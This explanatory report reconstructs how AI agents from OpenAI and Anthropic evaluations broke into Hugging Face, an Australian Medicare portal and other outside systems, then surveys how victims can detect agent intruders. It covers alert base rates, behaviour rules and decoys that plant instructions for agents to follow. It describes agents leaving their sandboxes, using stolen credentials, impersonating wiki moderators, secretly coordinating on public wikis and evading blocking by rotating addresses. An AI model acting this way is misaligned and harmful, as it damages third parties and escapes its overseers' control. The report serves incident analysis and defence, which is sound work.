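Files the agents had stored elsewhere led OpenAI's responders to Hugging Face. An earlier ExploitGym run had left a file on the platform of Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a company that hosts software packages and similar files. That file led the responders to one account there, which the agents had been using for storage. The account belonged to an ordinary user whose password had leaked. The responders found credentials for Hugging Face among its files.

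On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate these credentials (replace them and disable the old ones). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own response. The credentials OpenAI had found in its agents' files were the ones Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also turned up the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

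These three matches differ in strength, and only the hostname points directly to OpenAI. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used had been publicly exposed, so two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same ones. OpenAI writes only that the shared credentials made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. Anyone who found the leaked password could likewise have used the Organization 1 account. But two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to share both the account and the stolen credentials. Together the three matches make a strong case, and OpenAI could check it against its agents' transcripts.

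The companies had already been in touch three days earlier, on 17 July. After reading about the breach, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. To find the source, OpenAI would have had to ask what traces the intruder left and compare them with its own records, and it did not yet have a reason to do this.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face described an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a tool for security research, that worked across many short-lived sandboxes. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in a security evaluation had taken administrator control of one of its servers. The similarity would not have proved anything, but it gave OpenAI enough reason to search the evaluation logs for Hugging Face's name.

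### Whether the hostname could have identified OpenAI sooner

Hugging Face may have had the hostname for days before the call on 20 July. OpenAI doesn't give the name or say when Hugging Face's investigators found it. Outsiders can easily recognize a name that ends in a company's public domain, but not an internal name such as "packages-3". The agents had also encoded much of their data, so the hostname may not have been readable at first. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered.

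Even a recognizable hostname would have been ambiguous. An investigator who finds the name of an OpenAI server in an intruder's files could reasonably conclude that OpenAI is another victim, which was partly true here because the agents had broken into that server too. An intruder can also plant a name to mislead investigators. The hostname was therefore good grounds for contacting OpenAI privately, but not for naming the company publicly on 16 July.

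A private question to OpenAI about the hostname would probably have been enough to link the two companies' cases. OpenAI could have looked up its own server's name within minutes and would have found that the same service had been the subject of a security incident on 5 July. If Hugging Face had the hostname by 17 July and had mentioned it when OpenAI got in touch, the companies could have made the link three days earlier. That would have been two days before the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they reached its cloud secrets. If Hugging Face learned the hostname only later, asking OpenAI could not have prevented the delay.

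### Where the accounts disagree

The main accounts agree on the order of events and most dates but differ on several details. The table lists these details, with times in UTC where available.

| Event | One date or time | Another |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI brings the rebuilt Artifactory online | 6 July, 01:16 (OpenAI's technical report) | Listed under 8 July (OpenAI's summary) |
| The ExploitGym runs start | 7 July (Wijk and colleagues, on the scope of their review) | 8 July (Wijk and colleagues, in their findings) |
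| Agents gain full control of a program on the outside server | 9 July, 04:01 (noze) | 9 July, 11:34 (OpenAI) |
| Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face worker | 11 July, 16:07 (OpenAI's technical report) | 11 July, 17:24 (an agent's reasoning quoted in OpenAI's summary) |
| OpenAI first contacts Hugging Face | 17 July (OpenAI) | Listed under 16 July (Willison) |

Some of these differences may come from time zones, since the evening of 16 July in San Francisco is already 17 July in UTC. The two times for the first command may belong to different agents, since several agents repeated the same steps. For the outside server, the earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face worked from logs recovered from that server. None of these differences changes the intervals above by more than a few hours.

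News coverage caused a larger confusion. Reuters reported on 24 July that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice what its agent had done. Stimson (2026), in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, relays this correctly, and it fits the week between 13 and 20 July. The headline of Digi.no's *Reuters* (2026) could be read as saying the hack itself went undetected for a week, but the article quotes Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf as dating the intrusion to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion well before OpenAI noticed. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI had also been told by then.

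The times for 19 and 20 July rest mainly on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues reviewed only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's investigation of the incident. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Reuters' sources, cited by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, provide some support. They said that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which fits an alert on that Sunday. Forlini also notes that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

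## How long other agent intrusions took to notice and trace

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without outside help, about two days after the agents first obtained internal data. It is the only victim of a disclosed agent break-in known to have noticed before anyone else. The other victims whose version of events is public learned of the break-in from the company whose agent had carried it out, in one case 84 days later.

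The table lists the disclosed cases by date. Blank cells mark details missing from the published accounts. Tracing time is negative where the source organization noticed first. The wiki and the other websites are borderline cases because the agents mostly posted on pages that anyone can edit.

| Case | Date of action | Who noticed first, and how | Dwell time | Tracing time | Notification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
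| Espionage campaign run with Claude | 2025 | Anthropic, from use of its models, mid-September 2025 | | | |
| Anthropic's fourth evaluation incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, from transcripts, August | | | |
| Anthropic's first three evaluation incidents | April 2026 onward | Anthropic, from transcripts, 24 July | At most about 17 weeks | −3 days | 3 days |
| Hugging Face user accounts | 13 and 26 May 2026 | | | | |
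| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July 2026 | A moderator, as spam, 2 June | 9 days | 19 days, inferred | |
| Other websites | At least May to July 2026 | Outside researchers, by searching the web, September | | | |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, from a review of old runs, by 12 August | 84 days | −30 days | 29 days |
| Hugging Face's own servers | 9 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, from its own telemetry | About 2 days, counted from the first internal data obtained on 11 July | About 7 days | Same day |

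### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the impact relatively minor but the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable.

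Accounts date the break-in to 18 or 19 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports the prime minister's date of 18 June. Information Age, working from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November, puts it at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Both dates can be right, because that time was still the evening of 18 June in UTC.

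OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. The company dates the discovery to mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). According to Information Age's more exact timeline, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, Australian time. The working day of 11 August in San Francisco falls on 12 August in eastern Australia, so the discovery could have been on 11 August local time. Someone may have found the access days before the team documented it, so the 29-day notification time is a minimum.

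Counted in Australian dates, 97 days passed between the break-in and the prime minister's public disclosure.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has no record of the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows and Services Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI's email waits in the inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| The agency knows and the public does not | 11 to 24 September | 13 |

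Bot Mutiny also gives 84 days, but it counts from 18 June to 10 September, which mixes a UTC date with an Australian one. OpenAI sent the email just under 83 days after the break-in, and it went unread for another day and a half, which brought the dwell time to 84 days.

OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email was only five paragraphs long, though some of it must have taken work, such as the finding that the model had not reached patient records or credentials. But Services Australia could have started checking its own logs in August if OpenAI had sent just the name of the portal and the time of access.

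### What happened after the email arrived

OpenAI sent the email before dawn on 10 September to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's security staff opened it 35 and a half hours later, on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. They check this inbox once a day, but that alone does not explain the delay, because a check on the afternoon of 10 September should have found the email.

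Information Age used the released documents to trace the message through the government. On Monday 14 September, the security team began checking whether the flaw was real, and its head gave other technology executives in the agency "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. On Tuesday, the team confirmed the flaw with help from its penetration testers, who break into systems to test them, and Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

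Staff seem to have handled the message as a report of a flaw rather than of a break-in. OpenAI encouraged this by writing about a "security vulnerability", but its email also stated that a model had already used the flaw to read internal files. Confirming that a flaw exists doesn't show who has used it or what they took. OpenAI had the transcript, and its email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, 11 days after staff had opened the email, according to the Guardian's reporting as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Hugging Face and OpenAI took less time than that to trace an intruder that nobody had identified for them.

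By then, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on the evening of 23 September, which was 24 September in Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published four days later, apologizes for unauthorized access to Australian government websites, and Bot Mutiny puts the number of systems at four.

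### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had to look up facts on the web under time pressure. OpenAI intended them only to read the internet, but they found they could edit the wiki and used it to share answers.

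Whether this was an intrusion is debatable. Anyone may edit the wiki, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares similar activity on other sites to spam. But the agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators and tried to exploit flaws in its software. Either way, the case shows how long it took to notice and trace agents on somebody else's site.

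According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents first managed to post on 24 May, and a moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator had little chance of tracing them because they connected through rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

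Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The agents stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. If the first visit marks when OpenAI recognized its own agents, tracing them took 19 days from the moderator's cleanup. The public learned 75 days after the first visit that the agents were OpenAI's.

It is unclear when OpenAI's leadership learned of the incident. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, cited two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story and did not say when it had found out. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when it received it. Staff could have visited the wiki in June without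 senior officials hearing of it until August.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that Von Arx doubts the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. But an OpenAI team had already found agents exchanging messages on the company's package server in May, and training had continued, so disclosure would have needed to have an effect that internal knowledge did not. Outside pressure might have made the difference, but that is a guess. Mowshowitz's evidence that OpenAI held back information is stronger. Both the company's technical report of 26 August and its reply of 31 August to questions from members of Congress omitted the wiki.

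### How the researchers found the agents, and how firm the evidence is

After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers searched the public internet for traces of other agents and found the wiki without a tip. They reasoned that agents restricted to reading would need sites where an ordinary page request can also change a page. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which kinds of software work this way, and then asked for examples of each kind. The software behind DSEwiki was the second wiki program on its list. The wiki's edit history was public, so the researchers could reconstruct most of the pages that the moderator had deleted.

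Several pieces of evidence pointed to OpenAI. The agents called themselves OpenAI agents, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence alone, because anyone can use any name on an open wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct self-given names, a number that makes a prank unlikely but doesn't identify the company. The visits from OpenAI-linked addresses are harder to fake, but they show only that people at OpenAI read the pages, not that OpenAI ran the agents. The sudden stop a day later suggests that somebody there could end the activity, though the test may have happened to finish then.

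Together these clues were good circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, which the company then confirmed. The date OpenAI noticed is still inferred from the address records. The researchers could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, and they call their account a best guess. Their count of posts is also approximate. The wikis did not keep every short edit, so some deleted pages are lost.

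Once the data were public, other people could search much faster. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, used his own AI agent to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Within a week, a group of volunteers had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

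Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and much of the activity lacks independent confirmation. Matching names and phrases can show that two sites hosted the same group of agents, but not who ran them, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The dates help rule out imitators, because a prankster could have copied the names after 4 September but is unlikely to have done so in May, when almost nobody was reading the wiki.

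*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. They also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query an FBI site that publishes crime statistics. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found some of those queries on a public Vanderbilt University statistics page that lists requests to the university's website. The agents had sent the queries, including one user's key, as part of requests to that website.

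Using someone else's key is closer to a break-in than posting on a wiki is, and it is harder for the site to detect because the key is valid. The same problem arises with the Hugging Face accounts that OpenAI's agents used in May, and the table row for those accounts is still mostly blank. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that in July the agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

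OpenAI told ITPro that it reviews cases in order of type and severity, and is also examining lower-severity abuse such as spam. This is a sensible use of investigators' time, but it means the owner of a chemistry wiki is likely to hear from a volunteer or journalist before hearing from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began the search on Thursday 23 July. That day it saw signs that its agents had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By Friday it had found three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. It notified the affected organizations on Monday and published its report the following Thursday.

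| Incident | Model | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks a real company that shares its fictional target's name | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | 24 July |
| Agent publishes a malicious software package and enters a security company's systems | Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 24 July |
| Agent scans about 9,000 targets and breaks into one company | Internal research model | April 2026 or later | 24 July |
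| Agent breaks into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August |

Anthropic's July report gives no dates for the first three incidents except that the earliest go back to April. Anthropic therefore took 85 to 114 days to discover the oldest, but only one day once it started looking. The fourth went unnoticed for six to eight months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

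On 30 July, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three victims. The two that had noticed nothing therefore included a security company, the company attacked by Opus 4.7, or both. Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the company it attacked. PyPI removed the malicious package, but the removal did not reveal whose agent had uploaded it.

The first search missed the January incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that could have had internet access, and the agent overlooked the batch of transcripts that included it. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no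 others of similar or worse severity.

The second result is reassuring, but less than it first appears. The first search missed one of the four incidents now known, and staff discovered the omission only by chance. Anthropic already knew what all four looked like when it ran the second search, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident. The result also excludes any incident below the severity threshold.

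Anthropic notified victims within three days. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment, which it blamed partly on its wish to disclose quickly. But the correction concerned the models' motives, and the victims mainly needed to know which systems the agents had entered and what they had taken. OpenAI's 29 days of further investigation in the Medicare case delayed that information.

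### Who noticed first, and how far the cases generalize

Leaving out the wiki and the other websites, the table lists seven disclosed break-ins or campaigns with a named discoverer. The victim noticed first in one, at Hugging Face, and the agent's developer reported finding the other six. By comparison, victims found 52 percent of intrusions themselves in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The gap probably has more to do with how the cases came to light than with agents, because a developer searching old transcripts can find break-ins that nobody else would have noticed.

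Scale may also explain why Hugging Face was the exception. Hundreds of agents took part in that attack, while each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone. One large case is not enough to show that victims notice big intrusions and miss small ones, but size probably makes some difference.

No outsider was the first to report any of the seven intrusions. Outside researchers found evidence where agents had left text on public pages, but they had no way to find the Medicare break-in because its traces were in a government server's logs and OpenAI's transcripts.

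The cases are not independent either. OpenAI's review of old runs, Anthropic's search and the hunt that led to the wiki all followed the discovery at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's four incidents might still be unknown. The timing of the searches also distorts the dwell times. The January incident went undiscovered for longer than the April ones largely because both searches took place in the summer. An identical break-in a week before the search would have had a dwell time of days. A median from these cases would mostly reflect when the developers decided to look.

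Nearly all the cases come from two American developers that kept transcripts, searched them and published what they found. Other developers may have had no such incidents or may not have looked for them. Even these two companies' disclosures don't list everything their models have done. Anthropic's assessment leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5, and CPO Magazine mentions a long campaign by OpenAI's agents against a United Nations trade statistics website but doesn't date it.

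The cases show that an agent can break into a real organization with basic techniques, make no effort to hide, and still go unnoticed for months, but they can't show how often this happens. They are least informative about criminals, whose break-ins may stay unknown unless the victim or a third party finds them.

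## Detection inside the victim's network

When nobody else reports a break-in, the victim's own monitoring has to find it. Monitoring works in five steps. Machines record their activity and send the records to a central store. A detection rule, or a statistical model of normal activity, raises alerts on some of the records. Software groups alerts that seem related. An analyst or a language model then decides which groups deserve attention (triage). Finally, somebody calls a responder who can cut off the intruder's access. The alert delay builds up in the first two steps and the recognition delay in the other three.

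### Where each step loses time

Detection rules can only match activity that was recorded. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left traces in at least two places. They ran commands on the machines that process uploaded datasets, then used stolen credentials with the company's cloud accounts and with Kubernetes, the software that manages its groups of servers. Cloud accounts and Kubernetes can keep their own audit logs, so a company that collects records only from individual machines might see an intruder copy a credential but miss its later use. After running a honeypot, a decoy system for observing intruders, for several months, Bodolay (2026) found comprehensive telemetry essential for understanding what the intruders were doing (*Finding Signal in the Noise*).

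Detection also depends on how often a tool checks for running programs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run without permission, notes that a working agent can be a few dozen lines of code that run for a few seconds. A tool that lists the running programs once an hour has a 1 in 360 chance of seeing a program that runs for ten seconds. Continuous recording would catch it, but a person or program would then have to judge a short burst of activity without any context.

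The rules add little delay. A rule that searches the central store every five minutes adds at most five minutes. A serious delay occurs when an intruder's first actions match no rule, because no alert fires until a later action matches one.

Computers can group related alerts in seconds, but only after at least two have arrived. Some of this waiting can be deliberate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle way between acting on every signal, which is costly when most are false, and ignoring them all. Waiting improves accuracy but lengthens dwell time. That may be acceptable against an intruder who stays for weeks, but the fastest quarter of attackers in Palo Alto Networks' caseload reached the data in 72 minutes.

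In the documented cases, triage and alerting staff took most of the time. Hugging Face's software failed to page the on-call team, which may have delayed the response by more than two days. At OpenAI, staff correctly traced the port sweep of 27 June to a test run but let the run continue. Faster software would not have helped in either case, because the evidence was already there. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, considers OpenAI's failures fairly ordinary ones that most mid-size organizations would recognize in their own systems.

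### Known indicators and behavior

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two strategies for flagging records. Signature detection flags records that match prewritten descriptions of attacks. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine.

Narrow signatures list known indicators, such as an internet address that an attacker has used or the hash of a malicious file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Broad signatures describe behavior, such as when a program that normally only converts datasets starts a command shell.

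Indicators go out of date. Suppose a company notices an attack from some address at noon, confirms it by evening and shares the address with other companies the next morning. A detection rule based on that address will work if the attacker keeps it for a month, but will match nothing if the attacker dropped it at one o'clock. Many human attackers don't bother to change addresses or rewrite their programs because it takes effort, but an agent can do both routinely.

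Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security firm Sysdig observed in May 2026. After the initial break-in, an agent led the rest of the attack, which used 11 outgoing addresses and took under an hour. Blocking one address would have left ten others. The agents at Hugging Face sent some of their traffic through ordinary public websites, which a company can't block without also blocking legitimate use. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, expects this kind of shifting infrastructure to leave few lasting addresses to look for. Known addresses and other indicators still work well for searching old records. The credentials and account name that Hugging Face and OpenAI compared on 20 July were useful indicators even though the agents had stopped using them.

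Behavior stays useful for detection longer, because an agent that wants data from a database has to read the database whatever address it connects from. After the July intrusion, Elastic matched the published stages of the attack to detection rules it already offered. The first two columns below condense Elastic's list, and the third gives harmless activity that could plausibly trigger the same rule.

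| Stage at Hugging Face | Behavior that Elastic's rules look for | Harmless activity that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run commands on a dataset worker | A data-processing program starts a shell or a download tool | A maintenance script |
| Agents collect credentials | A program searches files and settings for secrets | A security audit |
| Agents use the credentials | Many secrets read in quick succession, or a first login from a new network | A new deployment tool |
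| Agents send data out | A recently created program contacts an unusual address, often after encoding data | A crash report from a new application |

Elastic has an interest in showing that its product covers the attack, though it says it does not claim complete coverage. Its demonstration replayed the intrusion with mock data based on public reports. The comparison supports the view that the agents' techniques were familiar, but it can't show when the rules would have fired on Hugging Face's systems or how many false alarms would have accompanied the real alerts.

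The main drawback of behavior rules is false alarms. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, agents edit files, install packages, run tests and open encrypted connections, as software developers do. A rule that works well on a dataset server, where nobody should be opening a shell, could raise false alarms constantly on a developer's laptop. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 methods of inferring what an agent is doing from its encrypted network traffic and found a similar problem. The methods often missed malicious tasks that resembled benign ones.

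Anomaly detection has an advantage when an agent logs in with an employee's valid password, because the only unusual sign may be that the account reads a database the employee never uses. But Axelsson warns that an attacker may train such a system to accept hostile activity as normal. Anomaly detection is also harder at companies that use their own agents, because an agent that does a different job every day has no stable routine to compare its activity with.

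### Why most alerts are false

A rule can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless events vastly outnumber hostile ones. Take a network with a million events a day, 20 of them hostile. A rule catches 99 percent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(hostile | alert) = (0.99 × 0.00002) / (0.99 × 0.00002 + 0.001 × 0.99998) ≈ 0.019

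The rule produces about 20 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 2 percent of its alerts are real. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare hostile events are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson considered a small installation with a few dozen computers and one or two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. In this example, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Raising detection from 99 to 100 percent barely changes that share, while cutting false alarms to 0.01 percent raises it to about 17 percent. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001 percent for two thirds of alerts to be real. Axelsson doubted that operators would tolerate even one false alarm for every real one. He based this on studies of power stations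 and other industrial plants, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

Elastic advertises that it cut its own triage time from 30 minutes per alert to under three. At 30 minutes each, 1,020 alerts a day would take 510 hours of work, and at three minutes each they would still take 51.

Requiring a second signal helps much more. Before any alert, the odds that an event is hostile are about 1 to 50,000. The first rule is 990 times as likely to flag a hostile event as a harmless one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so an alert from it raises the odds to about 1 to 50. If a second rule is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first rule's, an alert from both multiplies the odds by 990 again, to nearly 20 to 1.

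| Condition for an alert | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule fires | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Two rules fire, with independent errors | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Two rules fire, and the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 20 | 100 | 16% |
| Two rules fire, with independent errors, but each catches only 70% of hostile events | 10 | 1 | 91% |

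The third row is probably more realistic than the second. A nightly backup reads many files and sends a lot of data, so it can trigger a rule about each. In the fourth row, where the rules are weaker, correlation means that half the hostile events no longer raise an alert. In practice the two signals usually come from different events on the same machine or account, but the same reasoning applies. Signals from unrelated sources, such as a shell on a dataset server and a login from a new country, are much stronger evidence together than two measures of the same file transfer.

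Axelsson expected the problem to persist, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would not keep pace. Agents, however, can increase the number of intrusion records too. Hugging Face counted 7,677 attacker actions on Saturday 11 July. If each had left one record among a million, about 88 percent of the alarms from the rule above would have been correct. Among a billion records, less than 1 percent would have been. How much an agent's activity helps detection depends on its share of all the records on the network. An agent that reads a few files and leaves, as the one in the Medicare portal seems to have done, produces too few records to help.

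### What may give an agent away

Older honeypot data show how human intruders and scripts behave after logging in. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022) recorded 2.6 million successful logins to decoy servers, of which keystroke timing identified only 46 sessions as human. Those sessions averaged about six commands and never exceeded 22. Scripts mostly ran a single command. Longer scripts often ran identical sequences, including one that 1,367 addresses used to look for a particular brand of router.

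An agent acts in volume like a script but varies its actions like a person. On that Saturday the agents at Hugging Face together averaged one action every 11 seconds for 24 hours, although hundreds of them were at work. Most of the attack's 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). A script that fails usually repeats the same attempt or stops, but these agents kept trying something else.

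| Sign | Difference from a person | Difference from a script | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | Large | Small | The victim's own automation |
| Parallel attempts | Large | Agents vary their steps | A team of people |
| Many failures | Agents fail faster and more often | Agents change approach after failing | Software under test |
| Replies within about two seconds | Large | None | Slow models, or people pasting commands |
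| Comments and notes in full sentences | People rarely write them during a break-in | They vary with the situation | Scripts that a language model wrote |
| Obeying planted text | People may play along, slowly | Scripts can't understand it | Agents trained to resist |

Elastic lists further signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, perhaps because several were working in parallel or one had lost track of earlier steps. They followed skilled moves with malformed commands and took detours that no person would choose. Their searches contained terms from the test they were trying to pass, which hinted at their purpose. Elastic recommends using such signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking alone. That seems right, since almost all of this evidence comes from one unusual attack and nobody has measured how often ordinary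 users produce the same signs.

### Experiments with decoys

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) built one of the first decoys meant to recognize agents. They put vulnerable-looking servers at ten internet addresses and planted instructions in the greeting text, the output of common commands and some files. In one instruction, they asked any language model reading it to enter a particular harmless command before continuing with its task. A simple script would ignore the request. A person could follow it but would need time to read and type, so they also measured response times. In their own tests, agents running GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Most ordinary scripts were just as fast, so timing alone could not distinguish them from agents.

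In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. One followed the planted instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed it but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests a person. Dropzone AI, a security vendor, reports that the count later reached 12.4 million attempts, with nine flagged and three confirmed as AI.

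We can't calculate an error rate from the experiment, because nobody knows how many agents logged in and ignored the text. Agents were also so rare that a test that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the eight million interactions would have produced 8,000 false alarms, compared with eight possible agents. Agents are surely more common among attackers now than in that first trial, so the same test would be more reliable if agents still fell for it, but they may not. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models to reject planted instructions. Their decoys avoid this problem by requiring an agent to do something informative, such as writing a change record, before it gets the credentials.

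*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast a decoy can work. Before an attack, a language model reads a web application's source code, predicts which parts an attacker will target and plans lures, such as fake pages and fake credentials. A program then marks a visitor as suspect if they send text typical of an attack or a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms a visitor as an attacker if they open a lure or send attack text to one of the predicted targets, and from then on it sends all of their requests to an isolated copy of the application.

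The main attacker in these tests was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August. Without the decoy, ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 applications in an existing benchmark and 15 of 20 in a new set. With the decoy, it compromised none, although nine of the 40 runs were missing or invalid. The program confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the first set, and five requests and 20 seconds on the second. Claude Opus 4.8 did better against the decoy, succeeding 5 times out of 40, compared with 26 without it.

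To check for false alarms, the researchers ran a harmless program that followed links on each site. In 117 runs, the system marked it as suspect twice and never confirmed it as an attacker. Zero false confirmations in 117 runs is still consistent with a true rate of about 3 percent, which would send about 300 people a day to a fake copy of a site with 10,000 daily visitors. Unlike real visitors, the program also never logged in, searched or uploaded anything.

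The 20 seconds are a best case in other ways too. Each attacker had its own connection to the site, so the system never had to tell visitors apart. The planning model identified the flaw in only 22 of 39 plans for the first set. In the other 17, protection depended on the attacker touching something else first. In the slowest case this took 133 seconds and more than 31,000 requests. Roh and colleagues kept only one run per application and setting, and did not compare their method with simply blocking the same visitors.

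Agents may learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified common honeypots 97 percent of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19 percent of the time without them. However, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those, it made this mistake even though it identified another item as a decoy in the same report.

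Honeypots can also occupy an agent for longer if a language model writes their replies. *Honeyval* (2026) found that these honeypots held attacking agents about 2.6 times as long as rule-based honeypots did, which gives the defender more behavior to study. On average, they cost less to run than the attacking agents did.

Many ordinary websites try to tell people from bots, which gives them a different reason to recognize agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a web browser. When trained only to separate people from bots, three of their four detectors misclassified between 30 and 39 percent of the agent sessions as human. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors made no errors on agents in 30 repetitions.

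That result doesn't extend to every kind of intrusion. The detectors recognized the browser-control software because it clicks without first moving a physical mouse, but an intruder typing commands on a server doesn't use a mouse. The human sessions also came from people solving CAPTCHAs while the agents did other tasks, so the different tasks may explain some of the difference in behavior. The result does suggest that tools built to tell humans from conventional bots will misjudge AI agents.

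### When it helps to know that the intruder is an agent

A company can disable stolen credentials without knowing who or what is using them, as Hugging Face did. Roh and colleagues' decoy would likewise divert a person who opened a fake page as readily as an agent. Staff therefore waste time if they try to establish whether an intruder is an agent before containing it.

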